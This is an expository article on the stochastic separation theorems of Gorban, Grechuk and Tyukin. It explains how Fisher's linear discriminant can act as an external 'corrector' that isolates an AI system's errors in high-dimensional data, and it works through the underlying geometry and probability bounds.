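# Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin's "Stochastic Separation Theorems: How Geometry May Help to Correct AI Errors"

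## The article, its authors and the problem of correcting AI errors

*Stochastic Separation Theorems: How Geometry May Help to Correct AI Errors* is an expository article by the mathematicians Alexander Gorban, Bogdan Grechuk and Ivan Tyukin. It appeared in January 2023 in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* (volume 70, number 1, pages 25–33). The article explains that in spaces with many dimensions, a simple linear rule can often separate one mistaken decision of an AI system from a very large number of correct ones. Engineers can then add the rule to the system to correct the mistake without retraining.

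The *Notices* is the society's membership journal, and WordDisk's *Notices of the AMS* puts its circulation at about 30,000 members. Its readers are mathematicians of every speciality rather than AI engineers. Beebe (2024), who compiles a bibliography of the journal, describes it as one of the few society journals that nonmathematicians are likely to understand. The bibliography lists the article under the subject codes for geometric probability, random convex sets and pattern recognition, of which only pattern recognition has much to do with AI.

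Gorban (born 1952, died 21 September 2025) came to the subject from statistical physics and chemical kinetics. He held a chair of applied mathematics at the University of Leicester from 2004 and directed its Mathematical Modelling Centre. Grechuk, from Leicester's mathematics department, joined the work on AI errors by 2018, when the group extended it from a few textbook distributions to broad classes of distributions. Tyukin was also at Leicester in those years and had written the earliest papers in the series with Gorban.

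The article's argument developed in those technical papers. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, begin from the premise that AI systems will always make some errors, and that rebuilding a system to remove one error may cause others. They prefer to leave the system unchanged and add a small external device that intervenes when the error is about to recur. The device has to distinguish the bad situation from an enormous number of good ones. If the data are truly high-dimensional, one linear rule with an explicit formula can do this with high probability, even when the number of good situations grows exponentially with the dimension. This is surprising because the task seems about as hard as building the original system. The condition on dimension matters because the data of a working AI system may vary in far fewer directions than their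 format suggests.

### The case against retraining

AI errors have many sources. In the journal version of the group's first paper, Gorban, Burton and colleagues mention incomplete, insufficient or obsolete information at the design stage, and oversensitivity to some signals. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, add software faults and unintended use, but regard uncertainty in the data and in the training process as the universal cause, because no dataset covers everything that can happen. They also reject the usual assurance that the error rate measured in testing will hold in use, because it assumes that real situations are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, which they consider a very strong hypothesis. Gorban (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the errors are often "non-human",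 or unlike those a person would make, and so harder to anticipate.

The 2018 paper on linear discriminants uses police face recognition as an example. Gorban and colleagues cite reports that 98% of the Metropolitan Police's matches and 91% of South Wales Police's matches were false. They also cite experts in statistics who thought these figures were probably a misunderstanding and could not be verified from the data presented. This dispute weakens the example, but it doesn't remove the concern that a false match leaves an innocent person having to prove their innocence.

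In the 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues give five reasons why it is rarely possible to correct a big system's error by adding the failed case to the training data and retraining. Preserving the existing skills requires the full set of training data. Retraining for each error takes significant computing resources. It may also introduce new errors. Even with all the data, retraining is not guaranteed to preserve the existing skills, and the probability of damaging them is unknown beforehand.

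These objections are made in principle, without measurements to support them, and they apply most directly to retraining on the full dataset. Engineers can instead continue training briefly on the new example or a small batch of similar ones, which largely avoids the first two objections. But because this leaves out most of the original data, the system is more likely to lose old skills, and the other three objections become stronger. The case against retraining seems strongest when someone must fix an error quickly, on many machines at once, with some assurance that nothing else has changed.

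The 2021 paper also warns that a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those of earlier decades, would come if the problem of errors went unsolved. No such winter has come in the five years since, although the errors persist.

### What a corrector is

The group calls an AI system that is already trained and in use a *legacy system*. A *corrector* is a small external device that recognises situations where the legacy system is likely to err and replaces its decision there. It has two parts:

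- a classifier, which sorts situations into "high risk of error" and "normal";
- a new decision rule, which supplies the output in the high-risk situations.

Suppose a camera system reports a pedestrian where there is only a lamp post. The corrector needs a classifier to recognise that situation when it recurs, and a decision rule to change the answer to "no pedestrian". The replacement is easy for a yes-or-no question, since only one other answer exists. It is harder when a system chooses among a thousand labels, because knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal the right one. The theory mostly does not cover this problem. Gorban and colleagues treat the classifier as the universal part of the corrector, the same in kind for any AI system, and the decision rule as specific to the task.

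The classifier can use the legacy system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. For a neural network that recognises images, these would be the pixels, the activity of the artificial neurons in the intermediate layers, and the final scores. Together, the numbers form a long list that describes one situation. The internal signals are important because they can supply hundreds or thousands of numbers per situation, and the method needs many dimensions to work.

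In the 2018 paper the group lists four technical requirements for an "ideal" corrector. It should be simple, preserve the legacy system's skills where that system works well, learn fast without the repeated small adjustments normally used to train neural networks, and allow the correction of new mistakes without destroying earlier fixes. The 2021 paper adds the practical advantage of reversibility. The legacy system remains intact, so an engineer can restore it by removing the corrector. Retraining can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the old system, and restoring that copy removes all of that retraining's fixes at once.

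One corrector can deal with several errors, preferably after someone has grouped similar errors together. The group proposes a cascade for further errors, in which the legacy system and its first corrector are treated as a new legacy system that can receive its own corrector, and this step can be repeated. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) acknowledges that the correctors could conflict if the system makes too many mistakes. Correctors suit a good system with occasional faults but cannot fix a bad one.

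An error also has to be detected before it can be corrected. A corrector is trained on situations in which the legacy system worked normally and on a set of labelled errors, perhaps only one. The labels may come from human inspection, other AI systems or signals of success and failure in the outside world, but Gorban and colleagues treat the choice among these as outside the scope of their work. When a single labelled error suffices and a direct formula gives the corrector, the procedure is called a *one-shot correction*.

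A corrector leaves the legacy system untouched, so the correction can be reversed, but it can still do harm. If the classifier mistakes a normal situation for an error, the new rule overrides a correct decision, and the combined system loses a skill, as it can through retraining. Avoiding this harm depends entirely on how well the classifier separates the error from everything else, which is a geometric problem.

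### Separating a point from a cloud

The geometry is easiest to picture when two numbers describe each situation, so that each situation is a dot on a sheet of paper. The normal situations form a cloud of dots, and the error is one more dot, x. The simplest classifier is a straight line with x on one side and the whole cloud on the other. With three numbers per situation, the line becomes a plane, and with n numbers it becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat boundary that cuts n-dimensional space in two.

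Formally, a point x is *linearly separable* from a set Y if some linear functional l satisfies l(x) > l(y) for every y in Y. A linear functional is a weighted sum of the coordinates, such as 2x₁ + 5x₂. The boundary consists of the points where this sum equals some constant between l(x) and the largest l(y).

In two dimensions, the method would fail for most points. A line can separate one point from the rest of a set only if that point is a corner of the set's outline. If a thousand points are scattered at random over a disc, only about 34 of them on average are corners. In high dimensions, however, there can be a high probability that every point of even a very large random set is a corner.

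Even when a separating hyperplane exists, finding it can be slow with general methods such as support vector machines, which search for the boundary with the widest margin. Gorban and colleagues estimate that, in practice, these methods take between M² and M³ operations for M data points. For a million recorded situations, M² is a trillion. They prefer *Fisher's linear discriminant*, a classical statistical rule. For data of a fixed dimension n, it takes a number of operations proportional to M to measure how the data are spread, and then roughly n³ at most to invert one n × n matrix.

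Before applying the rule, one *centres* the data by subtracting the average point, so that the cloud sits around the origin. Next one discards directions in which the data hardly vary, because dividing by a tiny spread would amplify the noise. Then one *whitens* the remaining data, rescaling them so that the cloud has the same spread in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. This makes a long, thin, tilted cloud roughly round. Without whitening, the result would depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether one coordinate is measured in metres or millimetres.

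After that no search is needed. Draw an arrow from the origin to the error x, and place the boundary at right angles to the arrow, a fixed fraction α of the way along it, with α between 0 and 1. In symbols, x is *Fisher-separable* from y with threshold α if

(x, y) ≤ α (x, x),

where (x, y) is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Suppose that x = (3, 1) and α = 0.8. Then (x, x) = 10 and the boundary value is 8. A normal situation at (1, 2) gives 3 + 2 = 5 and lies safely on the other side. One at (2.5, 1) gives 7.5 + 1 = 8.5, so the corrector would wrongly treat it as an error. Raising α to 0.9 would spare it, at the price of a narrower rule that catches fewer near-repeats of the original mistake.

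In the original coordinates, with m for the mean of the cloud and S for its covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations that whitening removes), the same condition reads

(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m) ≤ α (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

The corrector is built entirely from the stored data and the single error. One-shot correction is fast because, once S⁻¹ is available, computing a new corrector takes little more than one matrix-vector multiplication.

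Fisher's rule tries only one direction, so it can miss a line that would separate a point from the rest. A point may be a corner of the cloud and still fail the test because another point lies further out in the same direction. A theorem that guarantees Fisher separability is therefore stronger than one that guarantees only linear separability.

### From the first papers to the *Notices*

Richard Bellman introduced the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1957 for the difficulty of optimising over many variables. The opposite idea, a *blessing of dimensionality*, came decades later and refers to problems that become easier as the number of dimensions grows. In 2009 David Donoho and Jared Tanner described several such effects as "surprises". The main one was that a random point is, with high probability, linearly separable from a large random set. They proved this for independent points from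 a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

In 2016, Gorban and Tyukin's group added what it called surprise number four, that Fisher's discriminant is enough for the separation. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) contained the first theorems, for points spread evenly through a ball, and linked them to the repair of working systems. Its co-authors included Richard Burton of the chip designer ARM and Ilya Romanenko, whose address in the 2019 published version is at the company Spectral Edge. The project had knowledge-transfer funding from Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, and a grant from a Russian ministry. In early tests, the group used correctors to remove false detections from pedestrian detection in video streams.

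Gorban and Tyukin's *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) extended the result to distributions whose coordinates vary independently within fixed bounds. The University of Leicester made bolder claims in its publicity, *New theorems could help robots to correct errors on-the-fly*, promising AI that could collect error reports and correct the errors immediately without affecting existing skills. A year later, Gorban and colleagues wrote that real data are not spread evenly in a ball and that assuming independent coordinates is also unrealistic. Gorban and Tyukin, now joined by Grechuk, tried to close the gap between these assumptions and real data in their 2018 paper by proving separation for much wider classes of distribution and partly dropping the requirement that data points be independent.

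In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018), Gorban, Valeri Makarov and Tyukin applied the same geometry to neuroscience, while still recommending it for systems whose complete retraining is impossible or too expensive. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) sharpened the estimates and noted that the properties that make an AI system easy to correct from outside also make it possible to attack. The 2021 paper dealt with data that form many small clusters, which the earlier theorems did not cover. By then the group had theorems, experiments and, according to DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, patents. The 2023 article presented the subject to a general mathematical audience. In a Moscow lecture in May 2024, *Data dimensionality and Stochastic separation theorems*, Gorban was still stating the problem in almost the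 same words as the 2018 paper.

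## Why one random point can be separated from many others in high dimensions

Whether Fisher's rule separates an error x from a normal situation y depends on the length of x and on how far y extends in the direction of x. For random points in a high-dimensional space, both quantities are almost constant. This is an example of *concentration of measure*, the tendency of well-behaved functions of many independent variables to stay close to a constant.

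### Thin shells and right angles

Scaling a shape in n dimensions by a factor r multiplies its volume by rⁿ, so a ball of radius 0.9 has 0.9ⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the two balls have the same centre, the smaller one fills 73% of the larger one in three dimensions, but only about 0.003% in 100 dimensions. A random point in the larger 100-dimensional ball therefore almost certainly lies within 0.1 of the surface, and half of the ball's volume lies within 0.007 of it.

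To compare directions in n dimensions, let v be a fixed unit vector (an arrow of length 1) and w a random unit vector. A sphere has no preferred direction, so we can choose the axes so that the first one points along v. The inner product (v, w) is then w₁, the first coordinate of w. The squares of the n coordinates of w add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average of w₁² is 1/n. The typical size of the inner product is therefore 1/√n. For n = 100 this is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, and for n = 10,000 it is 0.01, or 89.4 degrees. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, builds a newer separation theorem on the same identity, that the average of w₁² is 1/n.

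Knowing a typical size is not enough to bound the rare exceptions, and a billion points will include some. *Some insights from high-dimensional spheres* (Kůrková, 2019) bounds how common they are using polar caps. The cap around a chosen pole contains all unit vectors whose inner product with the pole is at least ε, and it covers at most e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere. On an ordinary globe, the cap within 60 degrees of the pole (ε = 0.5) covers a quarter of the surface. In 100 dimensions, it covers at most four millionths. Nearly all the area lies near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole.

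Kůrková regards this shrinking of caps as the essence of both the curse and the blessing of dimensionality. In n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but at least e^(nε²/2) directions can have pairwise inner products below ε. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, that is more than 480 million directions, which may be too many for a method that has to search through them. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* also describes how random points tend to lie at nearly equal distances from one another, about √2 times their distance from the centre, so methods that classify a case by its nearest neighbours become useless in their standard form. The same geometry produces the blessing, because few other random points lie in nearly the same direction as any given one.

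Physicists discovered these effects before data analysts did. Maxwell, Boltzmann, Gibbs and Einstein found that a gas of very many particles has practically the same average properties whether its energy is fixed or can fluctuate. Paul Lévy later proved the first general theorem, showing that on a high-dimensional sphere, a Lipschitz function is close to its median at nearly all points. A Lipschitz function is one whose value changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, such as the inner product with a fixed vector.

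### The excluded ball

Separation is plausible because random points in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In 100 dimensions, a random point x has length close to 1, while another random point's projection onto the direction of x is typically only about 0.1, so a boundary at 0.8 lies well between them. A proof must also bound the probability of exceptions. Gorban and colleagues do this in their 2018 paper using little more than the formula for the volume of a ball.

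Suppose that M points lie in the unit ball, each uniformly distributed and independent of the others. Fix one of them, y, and ask which positions of x would make Fisher's test fail. Failure means that

(x, y) > α (x, x).

Dividing by α, moving everything to one side and completing the square gives

‖x − y/(2α)‖² < ‖y‖²/(4α²),

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The bad positions therefore fill a ball with centre y/(2α) and radius ‖y‖/(2α). Its diameter runs from the origin to the point y/α.

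When α = 1, the boundary passes through x at right angles to the line from the origin to x. The point y lies beyond this boundary exactly when the angle at x between the origin and y is obtuse. By Thales' theorem, this happens exactly when x is inside the ball whose diameter joins the origin to y.

Because y lies in the unit ball, the radius of the excluded ball is at most 1/(2α). Volume scales as the nth power of the radius, so the excluded ball has at most (2α)⁻ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. A uniformly random x therefore falls into it with probability at most (2α)⁻ⁿ. This bound is useful only if α is greater than 1/2, since otherwise the excluded ball could be as large as the unit ball.

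It remains to count pairs. There are M(M − 1) ordered pairs among M points, and the order matters, because a long vector may be separable from a short one in the same direction while the short one is not separable from the long one. The probability that at least one pair fails is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. Hence all M points are Fisher-separable from one another with probability at least

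1 − M(M − 1)(2α)⁻ⁿ, for 1/2 < α ≤ 1.

### How many points the bound allows

For a 99% probability, the bound requires M(M − 1) to be at most 0.01 × (2α)ⁿ. The table gives the largest M that meets this condition, with the larger values rounded. A dash means that even M = 2 does not meet it.

| Dimension n | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 3 |
| 20 | – | 11 | 102 |
| 50 | 10 | 12,700 | 3.4 million |
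| 100 | 910 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The permitted number of points doubles with every two added dimensions at α = 1, and with about every three at α = 0.8. The result for ten dimensions is useless in practice, because any eleven points in general position there form the corners of a simplex (the higher-dimensional relative of a triangle) and so are linearly separable anyway. The blessing of dimensionality appears somewhere between 20 and 100 dimensions, depending on the margin and the amount of data.

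These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true numbers are somewhat higher. The derivation treats every y as if it lay on the surface of the ball. Averaging over the actual position of y, as Gorban and colleagues do for α = 1, halves the bound for each pair. This raises M by a factor of about √2, to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and 2.3 × 10⁹ in the last row, and from 3 to 5 in ten dimensions. For α below about 0.71, the simple bound is much too pessimistic because most of the excluded ball can then lie outside the unit ball, where there are no data.

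Correcting a single error requires separating only one random point x from the stored situations, rather than every point from every other. The point x must fall outside the situations' excluded balls, which together take up at most a fraction |Y|(2α)⁻ⁿ of the volume, where |Y| is the number of situations. With n = 100, α = 0.8 and a 1% risk of failure, there can be about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ situations, compared with 1.6 × 10⁹ when every point must be separable. The limits differ for the same reason as in the birthday paradox, where a match between any two people in a room is far more likely than a match with one particular person.

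In this version the stored situations can be any finite set of points in the ball. Gorban and colleagues stress that they need no assumption about where the set came from, so it may be clustered, correlated or chosen by hand. Only x, the point representing the error, is random. This makes the result more general, but it relies entirely on the error landing in the ball as if at random, and the mistakes of a working AI system may not do that. If a camera system takes a lamp post for a pedestrian, the lamp post probably produced internal signals like those of a pedestrian, so its point may lie unusually close to the points it should be separated from.

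### What a margin costs

The column for α = 1 has the most impressive figures but is the least useful, because the boundary lies at a distance of (1 − α)‖x‖ from the error and so at α = 1 runs through the error itself. If the same situation recurs with a small random disturbance, the disturbed point is about equally likely to fall on either side, and the corrector will miss roughly half of the repeats. Rounding errors and an imperfect estimate of the covariance matrix cause similar misses.

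Any point on the surface of a sphere can be linearly separated from any finite set of other points on it, whatever the dimension, so separability at α = 1 is automatic. High dimension matters when α is below 1, which requires a margin. If a thousand points are spaced evenly around a circle, each has neighbours only 0.36 degrees away, and α would have to exceed 0.9999 to separate it from them. In 100 dimensions, the formula that Gorban and colleagues derive for the sphere gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that two random points fail the test at α = 0.8.

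In the ball, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.8 reduces the guaranteed number of points M in 100 dimensions by a factor of about 70,000, but it ensures that no disturbance shorter than a fifth of the error x's length can move x across the boundary. Random disturbances may be much longer without doing so, because only about 1/√n of their length typically points along x. To guarantee 10¹⁴ points at α = 0.8, the data would need about 148 dimensions instead of 100. A margin is therefore practical if the data really have dimensions to spare, but not if they have only 20.

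### The 2017 theorem and what it added

The first general statement of the result, in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, has the form

M < a·exp(bn),

with positive constants a and b. If the number of independent random points stays below this limit, then with a probability chosen in advance every one of them is linearly separable from the rest. The constants depend on the distribution and on the accepted risk. The bound from excluded balls fits the same pattern, with b equal to half the natural logarithm of 2α, which is 0.35 at α = 1 and 0.24 at α = 0.8.

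Gorban and Tyukin's 2017 proof used the thin shell and the polar cap directly. Choose a radius r between 0 and 1. A random point lies within r of the centre with probability rⁿ. For any given direction, another random point reaches further than r along it with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(n/2), because the part of the ball beyond that distance fits into half of a ball of radius √(1 − r²). Adding up the possible failures, all M points are separable with probability at least

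1 − M rⁿ − ½M(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2).

With r = 1/√2 and n = 100, this guarantees separation with 99% probability for 2.7 million points. Most of the difference between this figure and 10¹⁴ comes from the margin. A boundary at distance 0.71 from the centre corresponds to α of about 0.71 for a typical point, and at that α the excluded-ball argument gives 3.4 million points.

The same paper extends this result by adding a second hyperplane. If the first leaves fewer than n points on the wrong side, a second at right angles to it can, in general, separate x from them. Gorban and Tyukin calculate that, with n = 100 and the same r, this fails for a random point in a set of 7 × 10¹⁶ with probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The corrector is still very small, with two artificial neurons instead of one.

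Gorban and Tyukin see the separability of points within the thin layer as the new finding. Classical concentration theorems show that random points lie close to a surface, but they do not imply that each point can be separated from the others. For example, dots in a thin ring on a sheet of paper all lie close to a circle, yet a dot on the inner edge is usually not a corner of the set, so no line separates it from the rest. In high dimensions, the points are also spread so widely in direction that each one can be separated.

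Part of this was already known. Gorban and colleagues credit Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi with the result that M uniform random points in a ball are all corners with probability greater than 1 − c² if M is at most c·2^(n/2). With c = 0.1, the probability is above 99% and the limit in 100 dimensions is 1.1 × 10¹⁴ points, the same number that the excluded balls give for Fisher's rule at α = 1. Bárány and Füredi also showed that their limit is nearly the best possible. So for uniform points in a ball, Fisher's one-step formula separates almost as many points as the best hyperplanes could, and a slow search for a better boundary would gain very little. This seems the strongest reason to count the Fisher result as a discovery in its own right, although the proof is short. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (2020) later gave sharper estimates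 for a ball with its core removed.

Zhang notes that such theorems concern separating one point from the rest of its dataset, and do not directly establish whether a hyperplane can separate two whole classes, such as images of cats and images of dogs. Gorban's group covers the separation of sets in other theorems.

### Kůrková's caution about uniform data

Věra Kůrková, of the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences, had worked on nearly perpendicular vectors with Paul Kainen since the early 1990s. Her 2019 comment on *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* is largely sympathetic. She traces the group's results to the geometry of caps and adds that concentration makes randomised methods behave almost deterministically on large problems.

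Lévy's theorem assumes a uniform distribution, and the first separation theorems assumed independent points. Kůrková calls independence a strong assumption and observes that data from real tasks often satisfy neither condition. Some forms of concentration still hold for non-uniform and dependent data, so she does not conclude that the approach fails. She also warns against applying conclusions about artificial neural networks to the brain, which is far more sophisticated.

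In *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin addressed the point about data and agreed that machine learning theory should be revised where it relies on independent, identically distributed samples. They defend the excluded-ball argument on the grounds that it uses uniformity only to infer a small probability from a small volume. The argument works nearly as well for any distribution that does not concentrate a large probability in a very small volume.

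## Which kinds of data the theorems cover and what remains unproved

Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin name two informal conditions in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. No very small region may hold a large probability, and extreme values must be very rare.

The simplest precise version comes from the 2018 paper by Gorban and colleagues. All the data lie in the unit ball, and the probability density ρ of the error x satisfies

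ρ(x) < C/(rⁿVₙ),

where Vₙ is the volume of the ball, C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The uniform density is 1/Vₙ, so x may be up to C/rⁿ times more concentrated than a uniform point. It is then Fisher-separable from a fixed set Y with probability above 1 − δ if |Y| < δ(2rα)ⁿ/C. With n = 100, α = 0.8, C = 1 and a 1% risk, choosing r = 0.75 tolerates a density three trillion times the uniform one and covers 828,180 stored situations. Choosing r = 0.9 tolerates a factor of only 38,000 but covers 6.9 × 10¹³ situations.

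### Independent coordinates and log-concave data

The 2017 theorem in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* covers product distributions, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and varies independently of the others. If each has a standard deviation of at least σ₀, then M independent points are Fisher-separable at α = 1 with probability above 1 − δ when

(M + 1)² < (δ/3)·exp(nσ₀⁴/2).

This guarantee is weak. Even with σ₀ = 0.5, the largest possible value, 500 dimensions are enough for only 141 points at 99% probability. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin later raised the figure to 48.5 million under the same conditions. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because whitening removes correlations between coordinates but can leave other forms of dependence.

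Log-concave distributions allow the coordinates to depend on one another. A density ρ is log-concave if −log ρ is a convex function on a convex region. Such a density has a single peak or plateau and falls away at least exponentially. Examples are the normal distribution and the uniform distribution over any convex body. Gorban and Tyukin conjectured in 2017 that these distributions have the separation property, and Gorban and colleagues proved it a year later. For whitened data, the bound is

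M ≤ a·exp(b√n),

where a and b depend only on the accepted risk. The square root is costly, because squaring the number of points takes roughly four times as many dimensions instead of twice as many.

*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* shows by example that no better power of n is possible for the whole class. Let the coordinates be independent, with densities proportional to exp(−√2|xᵢ|). At α = 1, Fisher's test fails when the sum of the terms xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is positive. The sum is normally close to −n, but a single coordinate can cancel it if x₁ is between √n and 2√n and y₁ is above 3√n. With exponential tails, the chance of this is about exp(−c√n) for some constant c, which is far larger than exp(−cn).

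M can again grow exponentially with n, as a·exp(bn), when the distribution is *strongly* log-concave. This means that −log ρ curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola, so the tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution.

### SmAC

The most general condition in the 2018 paper is *smeared absolute continuity*, or SmAC. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set of zero volume has zero probability. SmAC requires in addition that convex sets of exponentially small volume have exponentially small probability. Formally, there must be constants A > 0, 0 < B < 1 and C > 0, the same for all n and M, such that for every convex set S with volume at most AⁿVₙ,

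P(xᵢ is in the unit ball and outside S, given all the other points) ≥ 1 − CBⁿ.

All M points are then linearly separable with probability above 1 − δ if

M ≤ abⁿ, with b = min{1.05, 1/B, exp(A²/9)},

where a depends on δ and the other constants. The proof is short. A point fails to be separable only if it lies in the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex set that contains them. Bárány and Füredi had shown that the hull of even exponentially many points fills an exponentially small part of the ball, so by SmAC a point is very unlikely to land there.

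This generality makes the result much weaker. The theorem guarantees that a separating hyperplane exists, but not that Fisher's formula will produce it. The number of points it covers also grows slowly with dimension. Since b is at most 1.05 and a is at most δ/(2C), a million points at 1% risk with C = 1 need at least 392 dimensions.

In 2009 Donoho and Tanner asked which distributions behave like the Gaussian in this respect, and Gorban and colleagues present SmAC as the answer. SmAC is sufficient but not necessary. If a coin toss sets every coordinate to 0 or 1, the points are corners of a cube, and each corner is separable from all the others. But a face of the cube has no volume and holds half the points on average, so SmAC fails. The classes of distribution therefore overlap without forming a neat hierarchy.

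### Points that depend on one another

Gorban and colleagues credit the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton with the remark that a typical flow of real data is far from an independent, identically distributed sample. The theory avoids assuming independence by defining SmAC in terms of where xᵢ can fall once the positions of all the other points are fixed. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the pairs does not require independence either, but xᵢ must still be able to vary enough once the other points are known.

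Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin give an example in which it does not. Coordinates are measured from the centre of a cube, and each coordinate of y is +½ or −½ at random. The point x copies about half of these coordinates, chosen at random, and has 0 in the rest. The zeros add nothing to either inner product and the copied coordinates match, so (x, y) = (x, x). Fisher's test therefore fails for every α below 1, in any number of dimensions. An error that shares half its features with a correct case and is neutral in the others would be just as hard to isolate.

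### What "optimal bounds" means

The 2018 theorems for log-concave data left the constants a and b unspecified, so an engineer could not calculate whether a given dataset was covered. The 2020 paper supplies explicit numbers. Let f be the probability that Fisher's test fails for a random ordered pair. For independent points from one distribution, the expected number of failing pairs is M(M − 1)f, and it is below δ if and only if

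M < ½ + √(¼ + δ/f).

A bound on M is optimal in this sense when f is known exactly, because any larger M would raise the expected number of failures to δ or more. Keeping that number below δ ensures that every point is separable with probability greater than 1 − δ. It also rules out a case the earlier statements allowed, in which failures are rare but very many occur at once.

For the standard normal distribution, a simple sufficient condition is

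M < √δ·(1 + α²)^(n/4).

With δ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and n = 100, this allows 276,671 points, while the exact bound allows about 1.14 million. The table shows how many points are guaranteed under each set of assumptions, at α = 1 and with 99% probability.

| Assumption about the data | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Uniform in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
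| Standard normal | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Density proportional to exp(−‖x‖) | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Any whitened, strongly log-concave distribution at least as curved as the normal | 18 | 7,974 | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
| Any log-concave distribution with no preferred direction | 3 | 109 | 120,260 |

The normal distribution belongs to both of the classes in the last two rows. In 100 dimensions, the guarantee covers 14 million points if the data are known to be normal, but only 7,974 or 109, depending on the class, if the data are known only to belong to one of these classes.

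Two mathematicians at Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod, S. V. Sidorov and N. Yu. Zolotykh, studied uniform points in a ball with its core removed. Their paper, *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, proves linear separability with probability above 1 − δ for

M < √(δ·2ⁿ),

whatever the size of the hole. For 100 dimensions and a 1% risk this gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ points. It improves on the earlier estimates when the hole's radius is below about 0.87 of the ball's, and it also works when there is no hole, where those estimates do not apply. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin describe it as weaker than their own result. For the full ball the difference is a factor of about √2, although theirs also guarantees the stronger Fisher separability.

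Sidorov and Zolotykh also ran simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 points. Fisher's rule did almost as well as the best hyperplane at separating one new point from the rest. When every point had to be separable, the best hyperplane succeeded at noticeably lower dimensions than Fisher's rule. The second result qualifies the theoretical finding that Fisher's rule does almost as well as the best hyperplane in a ball, because that finding ignores factors that grow only as a power of the dimension n. Those factors matter at moderate dimensions, such as 33, where the exact Fisher bound is reached for 10,000 points.

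### Clusters and fine-grained data

Errors and correct cases both often come in clusters, because the world consists of distinct kinds of things. A dense cluster is a small region with high probability, which the earlier theorems exclude. In their 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues therefore replace points with *granules*, small bodies that each enclose a cluster. The results then depend on a granule's shape and the position of its centre, but not on how the data are spread inside it.

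For spherical granules of radius R, the excluded balls from the original proof grow. Their radius is now at most

ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α),

and a random granule is separable from |Y| others with probability above 1 − δ if |Y| < (δ/C)(r/ξ)ⁿ. With α = r = 0.9, C = 1, R = 0.1 and a 1% risk, 100 dimensions are enough for about 92,600 granules. For single points, the same formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁸. Once R exceeds 0.16, ξ is larger than r and the guarantee disappears in any number of dimensions.

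Long, thin clusters are less of a problem than this suggests. A half-space contains a line segment whenever it contains both ends, so a segment of any length counts as only two points. The 2021 paper extends the idea to ellipsoids that are long in a few directions and short in the rest. A random x is almost perpendicular to the few long axes, so the length along them hardly affects the test. This fails if a cluster's position and orientation are linked. For example, if an ellipsoid's longest half-axis has length 1 and points from its centre towards the origin, the ellipsoid contains the origin, and no boundary can separate the ellipsoid from the origin. The theorem therefore requires the centre to remain uncertain even when the orientation is known.

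### Intrinsic dimension

In every bound, n must be the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. According to a 2024 presentation from Lobachevsky University, this intrinsic dimension must be much greater than log N, where N is the number of examples. How much greater depends on the distribution. For a million points, the natural logarithm of N is 13.8, but at 99% probability with α = 1, the data must have 46 dimensions if the points are uniformly distributed in a ball and 85 if they are normally distributed.

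Data with 1,000 features that vary in only 10 dimensions behave like the 10-dimensional case, where the exact bounds allow five points from a uniform distribution and not even two from a normal one. The other 990 directions do not help because they hold only noise, which one discards before whitening. Gorban and colleagues describe a toxicity test that recorded 522,242 numbers for each of 62 chemicals, but five dimensions were enough to classify the chemicals with over 90% sensitivity and specificity.

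The usual estimate of dimension comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and counts how many are needed. It can overestimate, because data along a curved line may spread over many directions while varying in only one. In 2018 Gorban and colleagues introduced an estimate based on separability itself. They measure how often Fisher's test fails for pairs of data points, and then look for the dimension in which uniform points on a sphere would fail equally often. For large n, that failure probability is approximately

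(1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n − 2))).

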